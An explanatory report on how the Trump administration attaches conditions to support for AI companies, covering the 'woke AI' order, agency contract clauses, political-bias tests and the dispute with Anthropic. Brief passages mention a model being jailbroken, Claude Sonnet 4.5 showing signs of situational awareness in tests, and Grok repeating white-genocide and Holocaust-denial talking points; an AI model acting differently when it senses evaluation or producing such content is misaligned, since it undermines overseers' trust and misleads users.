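# Conditional US government support for AI companies and the administration's attacks on Anthropic, 2025–2026

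## What does the US government offer AI companies, and how can it attach conditions?

Since 2025 President Donald Trump's administration has given American AI companies contracts, relief from regulation and much public praise, and has asked for things in return. For example, it wants the language models that federal agencies buy not to push an ideology on their users. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) wants to use the models it pays for in any lawful way, regardless of the limits their makers prefer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to agree to this. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. A federal judge permanently blocked the label that August, but the Pentagon says it will not take the company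 back as a supplier.

Conditional patronage is a convenient name for an arrangement in which officials can grant or withdraw government benefits according to how far a company meets their political or contractual demands. Conditions are not improper in themselves. Every large buyer sets terms, and a government that helped an industry and asked for nothing in return would also be criticised. It is harder to judge whether government favour protects only the companies that conform, which depends on what the benefits are, who controls them and what officials can do to a company that refuses.

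### The companies and the officials

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Nvidia designs the chips that most of them train on. It is not a frontier lab, but it has much the same dealings with the federal government.

Trump sets the government's position on AI himself, often in social media posts. For his first year back in office, his chief AI adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host whom Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley supporters and fundraisers. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Sacks helped build the administration's policy of moving fast, removing regulation, and treating China, rather than catastrophic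 risk, as the main threat. Sacks, a special government employee limited to 130 days of service, left the post in March 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he would become co-chair of the president's science council alongside Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The date of a remark by Sacks matters because he spoke as the White House official in charge of AI until the spring of 2026 and has since spoken as an outside adviser, though one who still has direct access to the president.

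Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff at the time, then coordinated AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, his AI czar. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI).

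Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, makes the decisions at the Pentagon. He still held the post in October 2026, when PBS News' *A look at Hegseth's attempts to reshape the Pentagon* (2026) noted that he was speeding up work on autonomous weapons, one reason the limits in an AI contract matter to him. His under secretary Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the department's chief technology officer and handled the dispute with Anthropic. Michael has since also become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he manages the government's relationship with all the AI labs.

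Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, runs the department that licenses exports of advanced chips and can restrict exports of other technology, including AI models. He has been under scrutiny for his handling of chip sales to China, but Trump said in November 2026 that he did not plan to replace him, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026).

These people sometimes disagree, so one department may favour a lab that another does not. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Lutnick. Curi (2026) concluded in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

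### What is on offer

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, 2025, is the fullest statement of what the administration intends to do for the industry. Trump's preface calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions under three headings, which the White House (2025) gave in its announcement as innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), calls the plan's goals nonbinding, and a company benefits from the plan only when an agency acts.

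What the agencies have to give comes to roughly this:

- **Contracts.** These bring revenue, and they also tell other cautious buyers that the product is good enough for the government.
- **Security authorisations.** A cloud service normally needs one before a civilian agency can use it, under a programme called FedRAMP, and classified networks have stricter approvals of their own. A lab without the right authorisation cannot compete for the work, however good its model is.
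- **Chips, power and foreign markets.** The plan promises faster permits for data centres and more electricity to run them. It also proposes to keep American AI technology from adversaries while selling allies the full "stack" of it, as PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported.
- **Less regulation.** The plan includes what Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, called "another attempt" to stop states from passing AI laws of their own. At the federal level the help has been more concrete. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing frontier models before release. Trump watered down the plan for a 90-day review, Basu writes, after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in frontier AI.
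- **Endorsement and access.** In September 2026 Trump wrote of the industry that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it", a post that CNBC's *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026) quotes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has a seat on the science council. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump's open line to technology leaders was a major reason for America's widening lead.

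Officials can attach a condition aimed at a particular lab only to those benefits they can give to one company and withhold from another, such as contracts, authorisations, export licences, council seats and praise. If Congress or the courts displaced a state AI law, every lab would benefit, including one that had criticised the president. A general reform of power-plant permits would also help them all.

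### Four ways to attach a condition

**A rule for all vendors.** On the day it released the plan, the White House also issued Executive Order 14319 (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The president can tell executive agencies what to buy only within the procurement statutes, and the order has no practical effect until officials issue guidance and write it into contracts. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of decommissioning its model. The order applies only to companies that sell to the government. For companies, the main advantage of a general rule is that they can read it in advance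 and see that their rivals face the same one.

**A term in one contract** requires only that the official have the ordinary power to sign contracts and that the other side agree. The most important example is the "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the maker's usage policy (its list of things customers may not do) forbids it. Emails between Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became public in court in 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, interprets them as a dispute over this kind of limit. If the parties cannot agree, the company normally loses only that contract.

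**A public threat.** An official can put pressure on companies just by making a statement. In October 2026, Michael said in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. That same week, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned the labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" when their systems misbehave. The task force's first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting did build on an accord that AI chief executives had signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

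A government worried about dangerous incidents may reasonably want to hear about them quickly, and it can issue a warning faster than it can pass a law. But it can be hard to tell a request from an order. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who got early access to certain models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people familiar with it told CNBC that it was not (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

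**A formal penalty** has the most legal requirements: a statute that grants the power, facts that fit the statute, and whatever notice and hearing the company is owed. The supply chain risk designation is one such penalty. The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes for it, and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) reproduces a CNN report in which she says that the military should have wide latitude in choosing which companies to work with, but that its actions against Anthropic amounted to retaliation for protected speech. The government must therefore meet a much stricter legal test to brand a company a danger than to decline to buy from it.

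Legal requirements do not always slow a penalty. Michael says that Anthropic once refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had jailbroken it (got round its safeguards), and that the company was under export controls within two hours. If his account is right, an official's threat can become a formal penalty within hours, before any court review.

### Three forms of conforming

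To conform is to meet such demands, and a company can do it in three quite different ways.

An AI company can meet the government's conditions by accepting contract terms, such as a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of its model. This changes who decides how the model is used, but may leave the model itself unchanged. The company can also change the model's behaviour, for instance by retraining it so that its answers on race or sex satisfy a test of neutrality. That may affect people who have never dealt with the government, unless the company builds a separate version for federal customers.

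The remaining form is public support, or at least the absence of public criticism. The day after the plan came out, the White House published a collection of industry tributes titled *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a quote from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump." Readers can't tell whether the author of a tribute is sincere, hopeful or nervous, and silence is even harder to interpret. Basu reports that people inside the labs fear warnings about catastrophic risk will come to sound like anti-Trump politics. If a lab kept quiet for that reason, there would be no contract or model update for anyone to examine.

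Whether a lab gave in is usually too coarse a question, because a company may conform in one way and not in another. As a buyer, the government is entitled to negotiate terms and specify the product, but it has a much weaker claim on the seller's opinions.

### When does it pay to conform?

A simple rule brings these pieces together. Let *C* be what conforming would cost the company, *B* the benefit it would lose by refusing, *P* the size of any further penalty, and *q* the probability that officials impose it. The company gains by conforming when

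*C* < *B* + *q* × *P*.

In a hypothetical example, an agency offers a lab a contract worth $100 million in profit. The lab estimates that accepting the terms would cost it $300 million, counting the engineers who would resign, the customers who would trust it less, and the dollar value its directors place on the principle. If the only consequence of refusing is losing the contract, the lab refuses, because accepting would cost it more than the contract is worth.

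Now suppose officials threaten to shut the lab out of all its other federal work, worth $500 million, and the lab thinks there is a one-in-five chance they will do it. The right-hand side rises to $200 million, but the lab still refuses.

Suppose the government instead threatens a secondary boycott, which would bar all government contractors from doing business with the lab. Many large companies hold government contracts, so the lab stands to lose $4 billion. At the same one-in-five chance, the expected cost of refusing is $100 million plus $800 million, three times the cost of conforming, and the lab signs. The threat is stronger only because the penalty reaches more of the lab's customers. The lab would need to see a 40 per cent chance of the smaller penalty before giving way, but anything above 5 per cent is enough with the boycott. A threat that most lawyers expect to fail in court can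 therefore still work.

The rule does not work for companies that would not give up a particular limit for any amount of money, because *C* then has no useful dollar value. It also assumes that a company that conforms will not be penalized. Instead, *q* should be the difference between the chance of a penalty if the lab refuses and the chance if it agrees. If the lab in the example still faced a 15 per cent chance of the boycott after signing, signing would lower its risk by only five percentage points, and refusing would again cost no more than agreeing.

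## What does the "woke AI" order require, and can a model meet it?

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, limits federal agencies to language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Hardly anyone objects to that aim, but officials have since written the test for whether a model qualifies in several different ways, some much easier to pass than others. This makes it harder for a company to work out what conforming would involve.

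### The order, clause by clause

In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump claims that ideological biases built into a model distort its output. He singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which he defines broadly to include both suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that gets a fact about race wrong has made an error, but one that mentions systemic racism may only be reporting what many social scientists think.

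The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first model is recognisably Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people and admitted that the feature had gone wrong. Two of the three examples concern images, although the order covers only large language models, which it defines by their ability to answer in natural language.

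The operative part defines the two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

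That last exception lets a developer build in an ideological judgment as long as users can discover it. A later clause lets vendors meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), specifications or test results, so the neutrality principle is partly a disclosure requirement. The word "intentionally" narrows the principle further, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it.

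Every new contract must require compliance and charge the vendor for decommissioning if the agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to correct a breach. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. Trump told his budget office to allow for technical limitations and to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which are roughly the computer systems that run intelligence, weapons and military command. The order doesn't give anyone, including rivals and unhappy users, a right to sue the government to enforce it.

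### What the budget office asked for

The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to turn this into guidance and took 141, releasing Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". "Woke" appears only in the title of the order, as Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted, and the rest reads much like the government's normal approach to high-risk contracts.

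Agencies must ask language model vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An email inbox is enough to meet the reporting requirement.

An agency can ask for more if the use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model directly. It can request system prompts, a description of what the filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's tests for political bias. It can also ask whether anyone modified the model to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one. Taken literally, that wording includes the US states whose AI laws the administration wants to displace.

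The budget office told agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Someone who stole the weights could copy the model. The office exempted national security systems from its memo but encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems too.

The memo's terms applied immediately to new solicitations, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director renews it.

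The guidance sets no score that a model has to reach. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) concluded that it doesn't prohibit any particular model and only requires vendors to supply information, some of which many developers already publish. The legal risk comes from an instruction that agencies label these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. That label supports ending a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose a vendor to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly bill it on false pretences.

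### The clauses agencies wrote

Agencies then had to write the contract language, and their tests were quite different. The most important came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the June redraft as looser in most respects but stricter on bias. GSA then retreated in the final version, summarised in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

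| | March draft | June redraft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Neutrality | Names DEI as a dogma | Bars "ideological dogma" in general | Drops the ban on encoding partisan judgments |
| Government's own tests | Allowed; methods can stay secret | Allowed; GSA reveals methods only if it acts on the results | Still allowed |
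| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap in advance | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

Suppose an agency ends a $2 million order because of bias and spends $800,000 removing the model. Under the cap, the vendor owes at most $500,000 and the agency pays the rest, although Trump's executive order puts the cost on the vendor.

GSA made these changes after companies and civil-society groups complained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that objected to the June text. Nvidia's chief executive had lavishly praised the president the year before. So a company that publicly supports the administration may still resist its contract terms, and a public comment period gives it a fairly safe way to do so.

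Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the final changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. GSA planned to extend it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Formal rulemaking still has to follow.

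The Department of Energy took a harder line in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8. The letter comes with a clause under which a model's default behaviour must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Trump's order targets manipulation and intentionally encoded slant, but this clause would also cover accidental slant. Read literally, it would protect the view that the moon landings were faked, even though the same clause requires factual answers.

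Department of Energy contractors must test for bias themselves, partly with "prompt pairs" that put the same request from opposite political sides, and recheck every year. If they don't fix a violation in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions, mark the contractor down in its performance record or terminate the contract. The clause doesn't yet cover the contracts under which private operators run the national laboratories.

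The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, more than seven months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the guidance consists largely of templates. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the purchase and its risks.

### Why neutrality is hard to measure

People mean different things by a neutral model. Some want it to treat opposing requests alike and write equally good essays for each side. Others want it to follow the evidence, or to give answers that readers of both parties would accept as fair. A careful model can probably do all of these when explaining the two parties' health policies. But if one party's position rests on a factual mistake, following the evidence will favour the other party, so the model can't also treat the two alike without making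 the mistake seem reasonable.

Merve Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, points out that models give varying answers to the same prompt and amplify whatever views are most common in their training data. A fair test of a model therefore needs many answers. Hickok also argues, in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), that language models have no way to determine what is factual. That is too strong, since a model can search for sources and cite them for the user to check. But sources often can't settle which facts an answer should include or what terms it should use.

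In the autumn of 2025 two frontier labs published their own tests. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model marked the answers for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier OpenAI models. It did worst on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics, so that figure is a poor guide to how often its political answers are biased.

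Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair requesting the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in a pair were equally helpful and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. A model can do well on this test by writing equally helpful one-sided essays for both sides, and Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28 per cent of its answers.

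Both labs designed the tests their models took and supplied the grader. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the leading models as leaning left, and Democrats generally agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

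This is the best evidence that the administration's complaint is more than a partisan impression, though it doesn't show that the answers were wrong, because readers can perceive a slant in an accurate answer. The labs have since replaced the models in all three studies, but an agency testing a newer model would still have to choose between these measures.

### One prompt under both principles

Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a chatbot, "Why do women earn less than men in the United States?"

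Truth-seeking requires the model to lay out the evidence on the gender pay gap. Some of the gap is associated with differences in occupation, hours and experience. Researchers who adjust for those differences usually find a smaller, unexplained gap, and they disagree about how much of it is due to discrimination. They also disagree about whether to adjust for occupation at all, since discrimination may affect which jobs women get. A good model can explain this evidence and its uncertainties.

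Suppose it also says that managers' unconscious bias may account for part of the unexplained gap. The order lists unconscious bias among the concepts that make up DEI, so one official could treat the sentence as dogma. Another could treat it as a hypothesis that researchers take seriously, and see leaving it out as a failure of truth-seeking. The order doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

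The vendor could try to satisfy the order by publishing a specification that says the model mentions discrimination and bias as possible causes of pay gaps, which would make the judgment "readily accessible". But the analyst may be using the model through an agency's own software and never have seen the vendor's website. The agency decides whether the specification is accessible enough.

The result also depends on the contract clause. Under the Energy Department's clause, a tester might ask for the best case that discrimination causes the gap and the best case that women's choices do, then compare the answers. A model that adds more caveats to one answer because the evidence for it is weaker may look biased. GSA's final clause requires only that the vendor make reasonable efforts, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The analyst asked for causes and got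 one that some people consider ideological, and it is unclear whether that counts as solicited.

### Is it a reasonable thing to ask?

The government has a good case that it may specify what it buys. A private user who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another, but someone who gets a letter about her benefits can't choose the model that helped a federal employee write it. She therefore has a reasonable claim that the model shouldn't push anyone's ideology on her. The order also disclaims any general intent to regulate models in the private marketplace. Gemini's pictures of history were wrong in a way that a buyer would want to know about in advance. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a critic of GSA's clause, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticise.

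She objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean different things to different people and might let an official reject a vendor for content he dislikes. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined her foundation and two other organisations in comments on the June draft, made a similar argument about "objectivity" and "historical accuracy". If nobody defines these terms and the government designs its own benchmarks, officials have wide discretion to decide who has complied. A lab might then change its model to suit the administration of the day.

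A lab may find it cheaper to maintain one model than two, in which case the public would get the version made for the government. But the Westwood study suggests that a lab may not have to retrain its model, because an instruction to be neutral changed how people saw the answers. The lab could give that instruction only to its government version. This would leave the public version unchanged, but make it harder for outsiders to find out what federal employees are using.

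Letting vendors assess themselves creates the opposite weakness. Hickok complains that the budget office relies on vendors' own benchmark scores and sets no minimum level of detail for model cards, so a vendor can satisfy it with generic answers. GSA and the Energy Department have since reserved the right to check more closely. But stricter checks give officials more discretion unless they publish the standard, and GSA's drafts let officials keep their benchmarks secret. It would be better to publish the test method and withhold only the individual questions, so that vendors couldn't train their models on the answers.

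### Has any vendor lost a contract?

There appears to be no public case, as of early December 2026, of a vendor losing a contract under the order. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not yet applied any. Since then, the agencies' published activity has mostly been writing contract clauses. Anthropic lost its federal business in 2026, and Trump called the company "woke", but the government used powers other than the order against it.

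Critics point to Grok as the obvious test of the order. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order, citing its output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust deniers' talking points. Hickok says the administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

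This looks like favouritism, but there are other possible explanations. xAI signed its 18-month federal contract in September 2025, before the budget office's memo, so the new terms apply only if an agency amends or extends the contract. Grok 4 also did very well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which would give an official a legitimate reason to pass it. The government may also be using a version that behaves differently from the public one. Outsiders can't tell, because the administration hasn't published its test results.

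For now, a vendor can probably satisfy the order with honest paperwork and a neutral system prompt, and has little reason to retrain its model. That would change if officials began to use the discretion the clauses give them, especially if they applied it only to some vendors.

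## Why did White House officials accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering, and does the charge hold?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people about AI to get regulation that would hurt its competitors. He objected to what the company's leaders said in public and which laws they supported, not to a contract or to how Claude answers questions. Those objections are a weak basis for government demands, but Sacks could still be right. A company that exaggerates dangers to hurt its rivals deserves the criticism.

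### The exchange of October 2025

The dispute began with an essay by Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work. Clark (2025), *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, was published on October 13 and was first given as a talk in Berkeley. It compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes, but with AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

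Clark's evidence was more modest than his imagery. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found more signs of "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI systems were also starting to write some of the code used to build their successors. He said he was "deeply afraid", but also optimistic that developers could get AI to work for people. He wanted the public to force labs to publish what they knew about job losses, users' mental health and models that misbehave.

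Sacks answered on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He also wrote that the company was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy".

Clark found this "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and he compared the openness it wanted from labs to the labels on food and medicine.

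Bloomberg then published a column titled *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had just approved Claude for government use (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). He said the real trouble was Anthropic's strategy "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025).

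Criticising the president is different from lobbying for self-serving rules, and a company can do one without the other. Sacks complained about both, which made it hard to tell how much of his anger was about startups and how much was about loyalty.

Others soon took sides. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make law for the whole country. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks called Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, endorsed Sacks. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that Sacks also accused the company of making "woke AI".

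Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's $200 million Pentagon agreement, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and the former Trump officials on its advisory council. He twice quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly. He also defended Anthropic's support for state regulation and denied that Claude was unusually biased.

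Axios observed that Amodei was doing damage control but had kept all the company's existing positions. He showed some public support for the administration without dropping the policies Sacks disliked. His efforts continued in December, when he met Trump officials on what *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) called a tour to repair relations. Anthropic kept its federal work that winter, until the contract dispute that led to the February 2026 ban.

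### What had already annoyed the White House

Anthropic had opposed the administration earlier in 2025 over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei called the ban "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, with nearly every Republican senator voting for the outcome Anthropic wanted.

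In September Anthropic became the only major lab to endorse SB 53, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, before it passed. There was also personal friction. Nolan reported that Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China than the administration did, and he did not attend a dinner that Trump gave for technology executives that month.

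The complaint that most resembles the later Pentagon dispute was about policing. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cites two senior officials who said the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service could do with Claude. For some top-secret work, Claude was the only leading model with the necessary clearance, so contractors couldn't switch to another one.

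The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively, for political reasons. They had a point about the wording, because the policy didn't define domestic surveillance. OpenAI banned only "unauthorized" monitoring of individuals, which seems to allow lawful police work. But Albergotti also wrote that the White House expected loyalty in return from the AI companies it championed. The vague wording was a reason to ask Anthropic for a clearer policy, which a buyer can do without expecting loyalty from the seller.

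### Where the idea of regulatory capture comes from

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape regulation for their own benefit. People usually trace the idea to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that he never used the phrase in it. Economists had often explained regulation as the government's attempt to correct market failures. Stigler argued that regulation is generally acquired by an industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

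Stigler treated regulation as something firms get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. One benefit they seek is a barrier to new competitors. His example was the federal board that licensed American airlines, which hadn't let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

Producers can win against a much larger number of consumers because each producer has more at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five firms $20 million each. No consumer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each firm could spend $1 million on lobbyists and still gain $19 million. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

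In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained why such rules often have respectable supporters. His article "Bootleggers and Baptists" took its name from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they sincerely believe Sunday drinking is wrong, while bootleggers like them because they make money when the legal shops are shut. A politician can please both groups while talking only about morality.

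Regulatory capture can therefore occur even when a company is sincere. The economist Sam Peltzman says in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that a rule that improves health or safety overall can still favour big firms, because they can afford the paperwork. His example is the cost of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works.

If Sacks was right, the rules Anthropic prefers should burden its rivals more than itself, and the company should benefit from them. Accusing it of fear-mongering also means claiming that its leaders think AI is less dangerous than they say. Anthropic could be seeking regulatory capture even if its leaders believe their warnings.

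### Who bears the cost of SB 53?

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A chip that does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost around $140 million. Very few startups spend that much on training. Most build products on someone else's model, and the law doesn't apply to them.

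The heavier duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, or about $1 million every 75 minutes.

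Amodei said the bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which isn't quite right. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) still requires smaller frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, though these requirements are hardly a barrier to entry.

If compliance costs every large developer $5 million a year, a lab just over the threshold, with $500 million in revenue, would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, while Anthropic, with $7 billion, would pay 0.07 per cent. This effect, which Peltzman describes, would help Anthropic against a lab of that size. But it would also help Google and Meta, which are far bigger, against Anthropic. A law that mostly benefits Google would be an odd choice for Anthropic if its aim were to gain an advantage over competitors.

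Anthropic did help shape the exemption, and says it proposed an early version to protect startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, records that they had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. Three business groups still objected that the bill was based on the developer's size rather than the model's risk, and so ignored some smaller developers with dangerous models. Sacks, by contrast, thought the law was hard on startups.

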